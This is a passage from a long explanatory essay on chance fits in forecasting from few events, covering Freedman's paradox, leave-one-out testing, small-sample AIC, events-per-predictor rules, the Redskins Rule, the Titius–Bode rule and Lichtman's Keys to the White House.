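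Freedman first ran a regression on all 50 predictors. He then kept only those with a p-value below 0.25, meaning that a meaningless predictor would look at least as important less than 25% of the time, and ran a second regression on the same 100 rows. He repeated the whole exercise ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, a blog post, repeated it 1,000 times and got these averages:

| | All 50 predictors | Only the predictors that survived screening |
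|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F statistic compares the variation explained per predictor with the variation left over, so it should be about 1 when the data are noise. It was about 1 in the first regression, and a careful reader would have concluded that the model explained nothing. In the second regression, the usual tests indicated a highly significant relationship.

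About a quarter of the predictors, or 12 to 13, should survive the screening. By the k/(n − 1) formula, that many meaningless predictors would explain about 13% of the variation if somebody had picked them without looking at the outcome. The survivors explained 31% in Alexej's run and about 37% in the run in *Linear Model and Extensions*. The second regression's tests are misleading because their calculations assume that the survivors were the only predictors considered. Freedman warned that standard methods, used uncritically, lead to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

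Screening also makes the model look more precise than it is. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 meaningless predictors, using a standard procedure that adds and removes predictors one at a time. For the predictors it kept, the 95% intervals contained the true effect, zero, only 42% of the time. Under a stricter threshold that kept only predictors with p-values below 0.05, the intervals never contained zero, because a p-value below 0.05 means that the 95% interval excludes zero.

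In another of their simulations, one predictor did have a true effect, of 0.05. The procedure usually missed it, and when it kept the predictor, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true effect.

### Leaving out one event at a time

The best protection against a chance fit is to test the model on events that were not used to fit it, but someone with ten events can rarely spare five. Leave-one-out testing is a compromise in which the modeller removes one event, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing event, and repeats this for every event. Least-squares regression doesn't require refitting, because the error in predicting a left-out event equals its error in the full fit divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the event affects its own fitted value. For a straight line fitted to n events, h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, where x is the event's position on the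 horizontal axis, x̄ is the average position, and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all events.

Bakun and Lindh, for example, fitted their line to five earthquakes. The 1966 earthquake was number 6, and the five event numbers average 3.2, so its leverage is h = 1/5 + 2.8²/14.8 = 0.73. The line missed 1966 by 0.18 years. Without 1966 in the fit, it would have missed by 0.18/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.7 years.

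| Earthquake | Miss with all five dates in the fit | Miss with this date left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1857 | −0.9 years | −1.8 years |
| 1881 | +1.5 years | +2.2 years |
| 1901 | −0.1 years | −0.1 years |
| 1922 | −0.8 years | −1.0 years |
| 1966 | +0.2 years | +0.7 years |

In the leave-one-out test, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) rises from 0.9 to 1.4 years. This correction is useful, but the line's next real forecast missed by 16.7 years. The test did not reveal the risk of such a large miss because Bakun and Lindh had dropped the 1934 earthquake after looking at all six dates, so none of the five tests included it. A leave-one-out test on all six dates would have included a miss of 10.2 years.

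The problem is even clearer with a yes-or-no rule. Suppose somebody tries a thousand unrelated rules, finds one that matches all ten events, and then applies leave-one-out testing to that rule. The rule has no weights to refit, so it again matches all ten events, each of which was already used to choose it.

A proper test would leave out each event in turn and repeat the entire search on the other nine. The left-out event then can't affect which rule is chosen, and meaningless rules predict it correctly half the time on average. But the ten searches share most of their data and tend to succeed or fail together, so a score well above five out of ten can still be luck. New events are much more informative, because each one eliminates about half of the meaningless rules that still have a perfect record. After five new events, which would take twenty years for US presidential elections, a thousand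 meaningless rules would produce an average of only about 0.03 perfect records across all fifteen events.

### Charging for extra parameters

Another remedy is to penalise a model for each number it estimates from the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a model as −2 log L + 2k, where L is how probable the model makes the data and k now counts every estimated number, including the constant and the scatter. Lower scores are better. The penalty of 2k is too small when events are few, so Lukacs and colleagues use a small-sample version with the penalty

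2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

With 12 events, a regression with one predictor (k = 3) has a penalty of 6 + 24/8 = 9, and one with four predictors (k = 6) has a penalty of 12 + 84/5 = 28.8. The larger model's penalty is therefore 19.8 higher, compared with only 6 higher under the ordinary criterion.

For a regression, −2 log L equals n times the logarithm of the sum of squared misses, plus a constant that depends only on n, so we can calculate how much the three extra predictors must improve the fit. Under the ordinary criterion, the larger model scores better if it cuts the sum of squared misses by more than 39%. Three meaningless predictors would cut it by 30% on average, and by more than 39% about 29% of the time. Under the small-sample criterion, the required cut is 81%, which meaningless predictors would reach less than 1% of the time.

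Without such a correction, these criteria can fail badly. R-bloggers' *Random thoughts on econometric models with (pure) random features* (2019) tried up to 99 predictors of pure noise and scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a relative of AIC that usually penalizes each parameter more heavily. A large model full of noise still scored better than one with no predictors. As the number of parameters approaches the number of events, the squared errors approach zero and their logarithm falls without limit, while the penalty grows only steadily.

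The small-sample criterion doesn't correct for the search, however. Its penalty for a model with four predictors is the same whether the modeller chose them in advance or picked them from fifty. Lukacs and colleagues report that choosing the model with the best score gives results similar to those of the one-at-a-time procedure. In their simulations, averaging the estimates over all 1,048,576 possible models helped. They gave more weight to models with better scores and counted a predictor's effect as zero in every model without it. The 95% intervals then contained the true value about 95% of the time. They still advise against trying every possible model, and prefer a small set chosen beforehand on the basis of theory and earlier research.

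### Ten events per predictor

Medical researchers who predict deaths or relapses often have few cases, and many follow a rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten events per predictor. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of events is the size of the smaller group. The ferry owner has five late springs and five early ones, so she has half the events the rule requires for one predictor. Twenty elections that split ten to ten would be enough for one.

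The rule of ten events per predictor rests on little evidence. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues, which found no major problem above ten events per predictor. A 2007 study found severe problems mainly between two and four, and a 2011 study found that substantial problems could remain even above ten. To find out why the three studies disagreed, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each.

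Part of the answer was that the accuracy of the estimates also depends on the total number of cases and the size of the true effects. Another part was separation, when a combination of predictors divides the two outcomes perfectly. The best-fitting weights are then infinite, and the software stops at an arbitrary large number. Earlier studies had mostly discarded such data sets, but used different methods to detect them. In one scenario where the true effect was 1.39, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 41.3, depending on the method. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak.

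When there are only a few events, a model can easily separate their outcomes perfectly by chance. If ten outcomes are coin flips, a weighted sum of five meaningless predictors, with a cutoff, can separate them perfectly about 75% of the time. So a five-predictor model that fits all of the last ten elections has done no better than a model with five meaningless predictors usually would.

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rule with a calculation for each model. Two of its requirements are that the estimated effects should need shrinking towards zero by no more than 10%, and that R² should fall by no more than 0.05 after adjustment. The required sample size depends on how common the outcome is and how well the model can be expected to predict it. A model to diagnose Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, needed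 at least 4.8 events per predictor, while one for recurrent blood clots in the veins needed at least 23.

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, calculates the minimum sample size for a model with 19 candidate predictors and an outcome that happens in 18.5% of cases. Limiting shrinkage, the correction for overfitting, by itself requires 378 people, or about 20 per predictor. Estimating the overall rate of the outcome precisely requires 232 people however few predictors there are, so a model fitted to twenty elections could not come close to meeting that requirement.

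Riley's method counts every predictor the researchers considered, including those they dropped. People who cite the method sometimes overlook this. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a study of lung cancer patients, had 136 events and 23 candidate predictors, or 5.9 events per candidate. The researchers used the same data to cut the list to five predictors, then reported 27.2 events per predictor as adequate. Selecting predictors this way made the test results misleading in Freedman's simulation. By contrast, *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, which had 18 events for six predictors, reports the ratio as about three and presents its model as exploratory.

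### Choices that nobody writes down

To see how well a search can fit by chance, a modeller can run the same search on data that contain no pattern. Fan, Shao and Zhou, in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), study a data set with 47,292 candidate predictors, from which a standard method picks 25 genes. They ask whether those genes fit any better than the best fit that chance would produce from the same number of candidates. The ferry owner could run a similar test on paper by repeatedly shuffling her ten ice dates among the years, looking for the best snow rule each time, and counting how often she gets nine matches out of ten. But she would have to search the shuffled dates as freely as she searched the real ones, and she probably doesn't remember everything she tried.

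Armarium Interreta's *How to Create Your Own Highly-Accurate Election Forecasting Model*, a satirical guide based on Australian elections, shows how many such choices there are. It deletes the 1977 election with the excuse that Labor's leader had already lost once. A modeller who fears criticism for this can instead start the data in 1983 and cite a change in the unemployment statistics as the reason. The guide also ignores changes in unemployment when the rate is below 4%, and recommends trying 3% or 5% if that doesn't work. Success can mean predicting who forms the government, who wins the two-party vote or who wins the most first preferences, whichever gives the best record. The resulting regression explains 99.97% of the variation.

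With four possible start dates, three definitions of success, ten economic measures and five cutoffs, even a model with one predictor has 600 versions. Many of these are similar, so a chance fit is less likely than among 600 unrelated rules, but still far more likely than if the modeller had tried only the published version. Vague predictors add more freedom. For example, some of the 13 true-or-false questions in the Keys to the White House, an election model, call for judgement. More elaborate models are just as vulnerable to chance fits. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) proves that a modeller with enough candidate variables can find one that, when added to the model, reverses the apparent direction of an effect and makes the reversed effect statistically significant.

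A choice can count as search even if the modeller never calculated the alternatives. If the 1977 election had fitted, nobody would have looked for a reason to drop it, so different data would have led to a different model. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls this the garden of forking paths. In Smith's version, a walker turns at random at every fork, and it is easy to name the spot where the walk ended but would be amazing if someone had named it beforehand.

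The search can also be spread over many people. If a thousand forecasters each publish one meaningless rule, about one of them will be right ten times in a row, and she can truthfully say she never tried another. Journalists then interview only her. Kagan made a similar complaint about the choice of Parkfield.

Registering the model in advance stops this only if the events haven't happened yet. Armarium Interreta points out that someone studying past elections can run the code before writing the proposal.

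### What a known mechanism changes

Understanding a mechanism before looking at the record can rule out most candidate rules. Suppose there is an even chance that one candidate is real and always right, and the rest are meaningless. With a thousand candidates and ten balanced events, a search would turn up, on average, half a real rule and about one meaningless rule with a perfect record. A rule that matched all ten events would then have about a one in three chance of being the real one. If physics or earlier research had narrowed the candidates to four, with the same even chance that one was real, a rule that matched the same ten events would have about a 99% chance of being the real one.

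A mechanism narrows the choice this much only if it is specific. "The economy affects elections" leaves hundreds of measures to try. A theory that also specifies the measure, the period and the direction of the effect leaves only a few. Direction is often the easiest part to check. In one of the regressions in Armarium Interreta's guide, the weight on economic growth was negative, so the regression predicted fewer votes for the incumbent when growth before the election was faster. Someone could defend that by claiming that voters turn to the incumbent in hard times, but the same person would probably have explained a positive weight too. An explanation that would have fitted either result doesn't rule out any measures, and neither do the theories that Smith's students made up after seeing how well the temperature in Bozeman predicted the vote.

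## What should be done with the event that does not fit?

The ferry owner's rule has one exception, the spring of deep snow in which the ice broke up on 10 April. She can count that spring as ordinary scatter, leave it out, add a clause that explains it, or take it as a sign that the lake has changed. Suppose her notes show that the lake froze unusually late before that spring, after New Year, and that this winter it froze in December. The same ten springs then give her these forecasts:

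| What she does with the odd spring | What she assumes | Forecast for the eleventh spring |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as scatter | Springs with deep snow vary this much | Late in 5 of 6 similar springs; 19 April ± 14 days |
| Leaves it out | Nothing like it will happen this year | Late in 5 of 5; 21 April ± 8 days |
| Adds "unless the lake froze after New Year" | The late freeze caused the early thaw | Same as leaving it out, because the lake froze in December |
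| Takes it as a sign of change | Snow no longer affects the ice as it did | If the odd spring was last year's, only one spring is relevant |

Leaving the spring out almost halves the range, because the standard deviation of the deep-snow dates falls from 5.1 to 2.6 days. Adding the clause gives the same narrow range and improves the rule's record from nine out of ten to ten out of ten. But if the lake had frozen in January this winter, the clause would have predicted an early break-up based on a single spring.

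How well she can tell whether the lake has changed depends partly on when the odd spring came. If it was the fourth of the ten and the next six all followed the rule, a lasting change is unlikely. If it was the tenth, she can't yet tell a change from bad luck.

### The cost of allowing one miss

Counting nine out of ten as a success makes a meaningless rule much more likely to succeed. Ten balanced events have 1,024 equally likely sequences of hits and misses. One sequence is perfect, and ten have exactly one miss, because the miss can fall on any of the events. Allowing one miss therefore raises the chance of a match from 1 in 1,024 to 11 in 1,024. In general, allowing one miss in n events makes n + 1 times as many rules match by chance.

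A thousand unrelated rules would therefore produce about eleven records with at most one miss, compared with about one perfect record. Allowing two misses raises the number to about 55. A longer record can make up for allowing a miss, since 13 matches out of 14 are about as unlikely by chance as ten out of ten.

*Will the 'Redskins Rule' dictate fate of McCain, Obama?* (Johnson, 2008), a blog post about football results as election omens, gives a real example. In nine of the ten US presidential elections from 1968 to 2004, all but 1988, the Democrat won if the Cincinnati Bengals had won their last game before the vote and lost if the Bengals had lost it. With 24 teams, there would be 96 rules of this kind, because a team's win could favour the Democrat, the Republican, the party in power or its challenger. About one of the 96 would match at least nine elections out of ten by chance.

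A rule with a clause added to cover a miss needs the same discount. If its author could have found a clause for whichever event the rule missed, all eleven of those sequences would have become perfect records. The ferry owner's ten out of ten with the clause about the late freeze is therefore no more impressive than her nine out of ten without it.

### The chance of another exception

An exception in the record is also evidence about how often exceptions happen. The Parkfield earthquakes and the ferry owner's deep-snow springs each include one exception in six events. Laplace's rule adds one to the count of exceptions and two to the count of events, which gives a chance of 2/8, or 25%, that the next event will also be an exception.

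A forecaster who leaves the exception out and then quotes a 95% range is treating the 25% chance of another exception as zero. If the range covers 95% of regular events and no exceptional ones, the chance that it covers the next event is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%. The chance of another exception would fall to 5% if the record held 38 events with only one exception among them.

Claiming 95% confidence after six events therefore requires a reason why the next event cannot be an exception, or why an exception would still fall inside the range. Bakun and Lindh had such a reason when they omitted the 1934 earthquake, because their theory allowed earthquakes to come early but never late. But the forecast relied on the same theory, and one early earthquake could hardly show that late ones were impossible.

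### Rewriting the Redskins Rule

In 2000, Steve Hirdt of the Elias Sports Bureau, a sports statistics company, wanted to link a football game played by the Washington Redskins (now the Commanders) to the coming presidential election. He told the Sherman Report in 2012 that he had gone through the team's press guides and compared the result of its last home game before each election with the election result. He first checked whether the team's wins and losses matched those of the Democrats or Republicans. They didn't, so he tried the party in power. In all 15 elections from 1940 to 1996, that party had kept the White House when the Redskins won and lost it when they lost.

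If Hirdt had named this rule in advance, it would have had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of matching all 15 elections by luck. But he had already discarded one version, and people could search many other teams and games for a pattern. A Wall Street Journal reporter later called him while running football numbers through a computer to find new election patterns.

The rule then got the 2000 election right. ABC News' *Will Sox, Stocks Tip Election Scales?* (2004), published a week before the next election, put the rule's record at 16 out of 16. It quoted Hirdt calling the rule a more reliable indicator of the next president than the popular vote. That Sunday the Redskins lost to the Green Bay Packers, which under the rule meant George W. Bush would lose, but he was re-elected.

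Hirdt rewrote the rule, in his words, with "tongue firmly in cheek". According to The Washington Times (2008), the game now predicted the result for whichever party had won the previous popular vote. Al Gore had won the popular vote in 2000 but not the presidency, so the team's defeat in 2004 now counted against the Democrats. The change affects a forecast only when the popular-vote winner lost the previous election. In the record from 1940, this applied only to 2004, so the change corrected the one miss and no other past election could test it.

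Before the 2024 election, the Washington television station WUSA9 described another version, in which the rule had "flipped" since 2004 and a win now favoured the challengers. The table compares all three versions, starting with the year Hirdt found the pattern.

| Election | Last home game | Original rule | Popular-vote version | Flipped since 2004 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lost | Bush | Bush | Bush | Bush |
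| 2004 | Lost | Kerry | Bush | Bush | Bush |
| 2008 | Lost | Obama | Obama | McCain | Obama |
| 2012 | Lost | Romney | Romney | Obama | Obama |
| 2016 | Won | Clinton | Clinton | Trump | Trump |
| 2020 | Won | Trump | Biden | Biden | Biden |
| 2024 | Won | Harris | Harris | Trump | Trump |

The original rule matched 15 out of 15 elections before Hirdt found it and two out of seven afterwards. The popular-vote version had matched 17 out of 17 when he wrote it and has matched two out of five since. The popular-vote clause applied again in 2020 and picked the right winner, but a coin toss would have had an even chance of doing that, and the rest of the rule failed in 2012, 2016 and 2024.

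The flipped version looks best in the table, with six matches out of seven, but only the 2024 election came after WUSA9 described it. From 2004 to 2020 it matched four elections out of five. Someone free to choose either direction would find at least four matches in five by chance about 38% of the time. The way the original rule was chosen also explains the apparent change in 2004. A rule chosen for its perfect record has no misses before it is chosen, so when chance produces the first miss, the pattern seems to have broken soon after its discovery.

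Sportswriters reported these records in whichever way suited the story. The Washington Times gave the rule's accuracy as 94% or 100%, depending on the version. Johnson's blog post repeated the claim that the new version had held for 17 elections and didn't mention that an older one had failed. ProFootballTalk (2012) complained that people largely ignored the 2004 miss. In Fox Business' *Why The 'Redskins Rule' Is Bad News For Donald Trump* (2016), Hirdt himself had doubts after two failures, though he compared himself to people who try to predict earthquakes.

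Beaujon's *Is the Commanders' Win Good News for Kamala Harris?* cites the economist Neil Malhotra, who thought it conceivable that a home victory lifts voters' moods slightly. That might help the party in power a little in a very close race. This possible mechanism does not support the clause, under which a defeat helped a sitting president because of how the votes had split four years earlier.

### Planets with a gap and three omissions

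The Titius–Bode rule has a better claim to be taken seriously, because astronomers made two discoveries that agreed with it. It dates from the eighteenth century and gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as

0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ,

with i = 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth, and so on outwards.

| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
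| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres, in the asteroid belt | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| Pluto | 77.2 | 39.5 |

When Titius and Bode published the rule, nobody knew of Uranus or of anything between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers found Uranus in 1781 and Ceres, the largest asteroid, in 1801, both close to where the rule predicted. Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from where it predicted.

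Some entries in the table also get special treatment that it doesn't show. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, point out that Mercury should have i = 0, which would put it at 0.55. The rule instead gives it i = −∞, which removes the doubling term, only because this fits better. Whether the asteroid belt should fill a planet's place is debatable, since it has far less mass than any planet.

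Statisticians disagreed widely about whether the fit could be chance. In 1969, I. J. Good left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, guessed that he should divide the odds by 5 to allow for this, and still found odds of 300 to 700 to 1 in favour of a real law. Bradley Efron replied in 1971 that fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to ten points with three exceptions takes a statistician to "the far edge of the known world". He repeated Good's calculation with a null hypothesis in which the gaps between planets grow with distance from the Sun, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. But as Hayes and Tremaine object, Efron had no physical reason for that null hypothesis.

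They generated random planetary systems by drawing nine distances uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale, and discarded systems in which neighbouring planets were too close together to be stable. For each of nine definitions of "too close", including no limit, they kept 4,096 systems and fitted a curve of the form a + b·cⁱ to each. They allowed these systems the same exceptions that astronomers had allowed our solar system. A fit could include one empty place, where the jump between neighbours was largest, and could ignore up to three planets. With these options, they fitted each system 260 times.

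Without the gap, between about 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System. With one gap and three ignored planets, the Solar System's misfit was 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average, but about 4% of random systems still fitted better in the most favourable comparison.

This success did not persuade Hayes and Tremaine, because earlier astronomers had chosen these exceptions to make our own planets fit. A random system might have needed two gaps and no omissions, but their test did not allow that combination. Giving both sides the same number of exceptions is therefore not quite fair if the kinds of exception were chosen to suit one side.

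They concluded that stable planetary systems simply tend to have regular spacing. If each planet clears a zone extending a third of its distance from the Sun in both directions, and neighboring zones touch without overlapping, each planet is exactly twice as far out as the one before. Regular spacing would also explain the two successes. A planet at 2.8 would be farther out than Mars by the same ratio as Jupiter is farther out than it, and twice Saturn's distance is 19. Someone who expected only roughly regular spacing would have looked for Ceres and Uranus in the same places, without the 0.4, the 0.15 or the special treatment of Mercury.

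A later study, *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), found that an exponential rule described the spacing of planets around other stars better than other rules with two adjustable numbers. The result supports regular spacing, but it doesn't show that the original Titius-Bode formula was a law, because the rule's numbers were fitted separately to each system.

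### When fitting after the fact is harmless

Philosophers distinguish prediction, in which a theory comes before the evidence, from accommodation, in which somebody builds the theory to fit evidence they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and guesses that the next will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists are identical, but most people would trust only the second person's guess about the last toss. Predicting 99 tosses correctly suggests some method of foreseeing them, while the first person's 99 entries would have been correct whatever the coin did.

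John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the evidence had no value in itself. He argued that people who do this usually have other knowledge that supports the hypothesis, and that this knowledge makes it stronger, so a lucky guess gains no support from having been made first.

Accommodation is also plainly sound in some cases. In an example by Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that a certain share are black. She proposes that about the same share of all the tickets are black. She built the hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it well. Her knowledge of how the draws work left only one number to estimate.

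Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that accommodation is a bad method only when the person doing it fails to guard against overfitting. The risk of overfitting may be what separates these cases. The urn leaves little room for it because one number has to match many draws, whereas Hirdt could choose among countless clauses to match only one election.

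This also explains why counting an exception as scatter is usually safer than explaining it. The ferry owner accommodates the odd spring either way, but a fixed formula determines how much the standard deviation rises, whereas she would choose an explanatory clause after seeing the spring it has to explain. Careful fitting can provide some of the protection of a successful prediction, but only if the safeguards also cover that choice.

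Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. A forecaster who has already published a rule has a motive to decide that an event that breaks it doesn't count. If she revises the rule to fit the event and then presents it as though it had predicted all the events, she misleads people about how much evidence it has. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, quotes a philosopher who compares lying about what a theory predicted to fabricating experimental results. Calling the Redskins Rule 17 for 17 in 2008 could mislead a reader in the same way, even if the writer meant it as a joke.

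### When it is sound to leave an event out

Suppose the ferry owner finds an old newspaper report that the army blasted the ice on 10 April in the odd spring to free a trapped barge. She now has a reason to drop that spring that doesn't depend on the rule having missed it. To check her reasoning, she can ask whether she would also drop a spring in which the army had blasted the ice on 20 April and the date had matched the rule. She should, because that date would be just as uninformative about snow. She should also search the newspapers for the other nine springs, since checking only the exception would bias the record in the rule's favour.

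The reason for the exclusion must also apply to future springs. She can announce now that she won't count any spring in which somebody blasts the ice. Her forecast then covers only a natural thaw, and if the army might come back this year, she has to allow for that separately. Many exclusions fail this test. An astronomer who ignores Mercury, Neptune and Pluto still can't tell which planets to ignore around another star, and Hayes and Tremaine had to try every combination. At Parkfield, a shock supposedly set off the 1934 earthquake, but two others like it set off nothing, so a forecaster could not have used such shocks to identify the next exception in advance.

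She should also report the forecast with and without the odd spring. If she trusts the snow rule, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of late ice with it (five late springs in six) and 86% without it (five in five). The range for the date runs from 5 April to 2 or 3 May with it and from 13 to 29 April without it. The percentages are fairly close, but the start of the range matters for the ferry. If the ice could go out on 5 April, she needs somebody on call from the beginning of the month, so believing the newspaper may cost her an extra week's wages.

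## How far can models of past presidential elections be trusted about the next one?

Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist, tried to predict earthquakes by looking for conditions that had often preceded earlier ones. At the California Institute of Technology, he and the American historian Allan Lichtman applied the same approach to US presidential elections. KCUR (2012), a public radio station in Kansas City, explains that they counted it as stability when the party in power kept the White House and as an earthquake when it lost. In *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980*, Lichtman and Keilis-Borok (1981) concluded that the results follow regular patterns that a few "common sense" measures can describe. Their checklist became known as the Keys to the White House.

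Political scientists and economists more often use regressions, which estimate the governing party's share of the vote from economic growth, the president's popularity and similar facts. They often fit these regressions to about 15 elections, compared with the 31 that Lichtman and Keilis-Borok had.

### Thirteen true-or-false statements

Each key is a statement worded so that "true" favours the party in power. If six or more are false, the keys predict that the party will lose. The 2016 scores below come from *Historian's Prediction* (2016), a press release from American University, Lichtman's employer. The 2024 scores come from Mind Matters' *P-Hacking*, another article by Gary Smith.

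| Key | September 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The party holds more House seats than after the previous midterms | False | False |
| 2. No serious contest for its nomination | Undecided | True |
| 3. Its candidate is the sitting president | False | False |
| 4. No significant third party | False | True |
| 5. No recession during the campaign | True | True |
| 6. Growth per person at least matches the previous two terms | True | True |
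| 7. Major changes in policy | False | True |
| 8. No sustained social unrest | True | True |
| 9. No major scandal | True | True |
| 10. No major foreign or military failure | True | False |
| 11. A major foreign or military success | False | True |
| 12. Its candidate is charismatic or a national hero | False | False |
| 13. The challenger is neither | True | True |

Anyone can check the House seats, but charisma and "major" success are matters of judgement. Lichtman scored four keys false in 2024, so he forecast a win for Kamala Harris. Smith points out that scoring any two of keys 7, 11 and 13 differently would have changed the forecast. Lichtman scored key 11 true because US support had kept Ukraine going, and key 13 true because he did not consider Donald Trump charismatic.

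According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Lichtman chose the keys from nearly 200 yes-or-no questions. An algorithm compared how often the answer was "yes" when the party in power won and when it lost, and picked the questions with the largest differences. Even if coin flips had supplied all the answers, the best 13 questions together would have classified roughly 28 or 29 of the 31 elections up to 1980 correctly. The real questions were much more sensible than coin flips, but their close fit to those elections is weak evidence of that.

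*Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (Flinn, 1984), an online post by a colleague of Keilis-Borok, describes a test in which Lichtman and Keilis-Borok went through the elections in order and predicted each from the earlier ones. They got 1908 wrong and could not decide 1912, but predicted the rest correctly. This is a stricter test than a plain fit, though it can't fully correct for choosing the questions when all the results were already known.

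The 1981 version also had only 12 questions. Lichtman later dropped one about how long the party had been in office, replaced one about its previous vote with the key on House seats, and added the two on foreign affairs. Smith suspects that Lichtman made these changes to improve the fit to past elections.

### Which vote did the Keys forecast in 2016?

The elections from 1984 onwards are a fairer test, because Lichtman announced his forecasts beforehand. To score them, we need to know what he was forecasting. Presidents need a majority in the Electoral College, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who comes first there, so a candidate can win the national popular vote and still lose. In eight of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024, Lichtman's choice won both. These are the other three:

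| Election | Lichtman's choice | Won the popular vote | Won the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore | Gore | Bush |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2024 | Harris | Trump | Trump |

The record is nine correct forecasts out of eleven, whether they are judged by who won the popular vote or by who won the presidency. It rises to ten only if the 2000 forecast is judged by the popular vote and the 2016 forecast by the presidency.

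In *Allan Lichtman's Response*, a letter to an online magazine, Lichtman defends his predictions for 2016 and 2000. He argues that huge Democratic majorities in New York and California had made the popular vote irrelevant, so in 2016 he predicted only the winner. He points to a Washington Post interview from that September in which he said Trump would win and never mentioned the popular vote. He also predicted in the interview that Trump would be impeached, which would make no sense for a candidate who had won only the popular vote. For 2000, he maintains that Gore was the rightful winner of Florida and therefore of the presidency.

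The magazine's case is stronger. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* (2024) cites the May 2016 edition of his book, which says the Keys predict only the national popular vote, and an October 2016 article in which he wrote the same and added that they do not predict the count of electoral votes by state. Lichtman said he had finished that article before the interview. But the journal's editor told The Postrider that he submitted it the day after the interview and made final edits eleven days later. She later deferred to his records but did not withdraw the dates. The Postrider found no statement from before the election in which he announced a change. His university's press release originally said that the Keys predict the popular vote, and an undated correction changed this to the winner.

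The change would also affect the Keys' record on older elections. INFORMS (2008), a society for operations research, explains that the method defined the winner by the popular vote, and that the popular-vote winners of 1876 and 1888 did not become president. If the Keys matched the popular vote in those two years, a version that forecasts the presidency would be wrong about two of the elections used to build it.

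### Lichtman's explanation of 2024

Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency in 2024, so that forecast was wrong by either standard. Scripps News' *Allan Lichtman analyzes where his 'keys to the White House' went wrong* reports that Lichtman admitted the error but did not blame the keys, saying "You cannot change a model on the fly" because of one failure. He blamed the Democrats for publicly attacking President Biden and then replacing him with a candidate who had not run in the primaries. He also thought disinformation, xenophobia, misogyny and racism had cast doubt on the premise that voters judge a government rationally. According to The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024), he found it hard to decide whether Harris deserved the "no contest" key, and planned to spend four years checking whether his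 premises still held.

Lichtman was right not to rewrite the model after one miss. But the contest key doesn't explain the miss, because scoring it as false would have brought the number of false keys to five, and the Keys would still have predicted a Harris victory. Irrational voting could explain the result, but that doesn't help with the next forecast unless somebody can tell before an election whether voters will be rational. Otherwise, the explanation can be used to excuse any miss after the fact, much like the supposed trigger of the 1934 Parkfield earthquake.

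### Regressions on the economy and incumbency

Most regression models are based on retrospective voting, which *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* describes as treating an election as a referendum on the government's performance. Silver notes in *Models Based on 'Fundamentals' Have Failed at Predicting Presidential Elections* that from 1948 to 1968 the link between the economy and the election result seemed weak and was often the opposite of what would be expected. In 1978, the economist Ray Fair found a modest relationship by using data going back to the 1890s.

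A well-known example is the "time for change" model by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, fitted it to the 15 elections from 1948 to 2004 and got

V = 51.1 + 0.106 × A + 0.724 × G − 5.15 × T.

V is the governing party's percentage of the vote for the two main parties. A is the president's net approval in June (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove), and G is the annualized growth of the economy in the first half of the year. T is 1 if the party has held the White House for more than one term and 0 otherwise. A party in its second term, with a net approval of +10 and 3% growth, would therefore get

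51.1 + 1.1 + 2.2 − 5.2 ≈ 49.2%.

The equation misses the 15 elections with a residual standard deviation of 2.3 points. A forecaster who considered only this scatter would quote a 95% range of 1.96 × 2.3, or ±4.5 points. But the constant and the three weights are also estimates. With four estimated numbers and 15 elections, there are 11 degrees of freedom and t is 2.20. For an election whose approval, growth and term are about as unusual as those of the average past election, the range is

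2.20 × 2.29 × √(1 + 4/15) ≈ 5.7 points either way.

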